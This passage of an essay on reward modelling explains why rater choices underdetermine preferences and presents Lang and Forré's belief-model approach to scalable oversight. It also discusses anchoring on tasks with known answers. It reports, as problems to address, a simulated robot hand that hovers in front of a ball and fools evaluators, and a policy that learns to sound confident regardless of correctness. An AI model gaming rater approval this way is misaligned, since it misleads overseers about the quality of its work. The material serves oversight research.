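Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the preferences and the planner. Given a program that reproduces someone's behaviour, a few more lines are enough to specify that the person wants to do exactly this and does it perfectly, or that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Both explanations are therefore almost as short as any explanation can be. The true one has to specify both what the person wants and how they go wrong, so it will probably be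 longer.

In reward modelling, the simplest explanation for why raters choose polished answers is that they value polish. The Bradley-Terry model comes close to assuming this, because it treats every consistent tendency in the choices as a preference.

Experiments do not fully get around the result, because it covers people's behaviour in every possible situation. Raters who switch from Y to X after learning that Y is wrong may have wanted the right answer all along, or they may have valued polish until someone mentioned accuracy and valued accuracy afterwards. Hardly anyone would believe the second explanation, but we reject it because of what we already know about people, since the choices fit both. The theorem therefore still allows us to infer what raters want, but only with assumptions from outside the data. In a level-k model, level 0 is one of these assumptions. Shah and colleagues'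 simulations also needed an assumption of this kind.

### Modelling what raters believe

One such assumption could describe what raters think an answer or an action contains. In *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré work out how a developer could use such a description. They start with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators saw the hand in front of the ball, thought it had grasped the ball, and gave positive feedback. A developer who knew the evaluators believed this could credit their feedback to grasping the ball instead of hovering in front of it.

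In their model, a person cares about certain features of the AI system's behaviour, such as accuracy and polish, and gives each a weight $R$. The true value of the behaviour is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The person's feedback uses the features they believe are present:

$$\text{feedback} = \sum_{\text{features } \omega} (\text{believed amount of } \omega) \times R(\omega)$$

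If the developer knows the beliefs, each piece of feedback becomes an equation for the unknown weights. Whether the equations have a single solution depends on how varied the beliefs are. Suppose a credulous rater sees an answer with a polish of 7, believes its accuracy is also 7, and scores it 7. The equation is

$$7R(\text{accuracy}) + 7R(\text{polish}) = 7$$

Even when the rater's beliefs are known exactly, the weights on accuracy and polish are known only to add up to 1, so the rater might care only about accuracy, only about polish, or about both. More answers of this kind would not help, because the rater always believes that accuracy equals polish.

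Suppose the rater checks another answer with a polish of 7 and finds that its accuracy is only 4. The two equations together imply that only accuracy counts if the rater scores it 4, and that only polish counts if the rater scores it 7. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity about the value of the AI system's behaviour disappears when the person's beliefs are varied enough that weighted sums of them cover every combination of features that can occur. They call such a belief model complete.

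No developer knows exactly what a rater believes, or even which features the rater has in mind. Lang and Forré therefore introduce "covering" models, which can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true belief model allows. A covering model that is also complete can replace the true one. Suppose a developer uses separate features for correct dates, correct sums and correct quotations, while the rater thinks only of "accuracy". The developer's model covers the rater's if accuracy is a weighted sum of the three features and the same weights convert the developer's account of the rater's beliefs into beliefs about accuracy.

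A more detailed model is more likely to cover the true one, but it needs more data to be complete. With ten features that can vary independently, the developer needs at least ten sufficiently different beliefs, compared with two for accuracy and polish. To cover the true model, it must also correctly describe what the rater believes on seeing each answer. A developer who models a sceptical rater as credulous will attribute the rater's feedback to the wrong features.

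Lang and Forré's preliminary idea of drawing the features from large AI models builds on existing work that translates some of the models' internal representations into concepts people understand.

### Anchoring the model on tasks with known answers

The most practical outside information comes from tasks where somebody knows the right answer. If experts establish that X is two points better than Y, and raters' choices imply that Y is one point better, then the raters' error is three points in Y's favour. With enough such pairs, a company could estimate how the error depends on length, order and polish instead of guessing level 0. It could then apply the estimate to tasks where nobody knows the answer.

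This relies on raters making similar errors on both kinds of task, which is doubtful. Raters can often check a sum or run a program, so they have less need to rely on polish. Suppose each unit of polish adds 0.2 points to their ratings on such tasks, but a full point when they cannot judge the content. If the company uses the 0.2 figure to correct the scores of X and Y in a field where raters cannot judge the content, Y's apparent lead falls only from 1 point to 0.8, so Y still scores higher even though it is the worse answer.

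The policy may also differ between the two kinds of task. When a program can check the result, training can reward correct answers directly, and a confident answer may really be more likely to be right. When only raters' approval counts, the policy can learn to sound confident whether or not it is right. Trusting confident answers would then be fairly harmless on the tasks used to measure this habit but harmful on the others.

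A company can narrow the gap by choosing questions whose answers it knows and giving raters too little time or information to check them. It could also estimate the error on the easier half of these questions and see whether the estimate holds for the harder half. If the estimate fails, the company has little reason to trust it on tasks that nobody can check. A correct estimate would be encouraging, but raters may still make different errors when judging moral or political advice than when judging difficult code.

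Another approach is to ask people only about answers they can judge correctly, and to carry over to other answers what they value instead of how they err. Lang and Forré mention this option. Under their condition, the answers people can judge must vary enough to determine the value of everything that matters in the others. If subtly misleading advice never appears among the answers they judge, the feedback cannot show how much raters would object to it.
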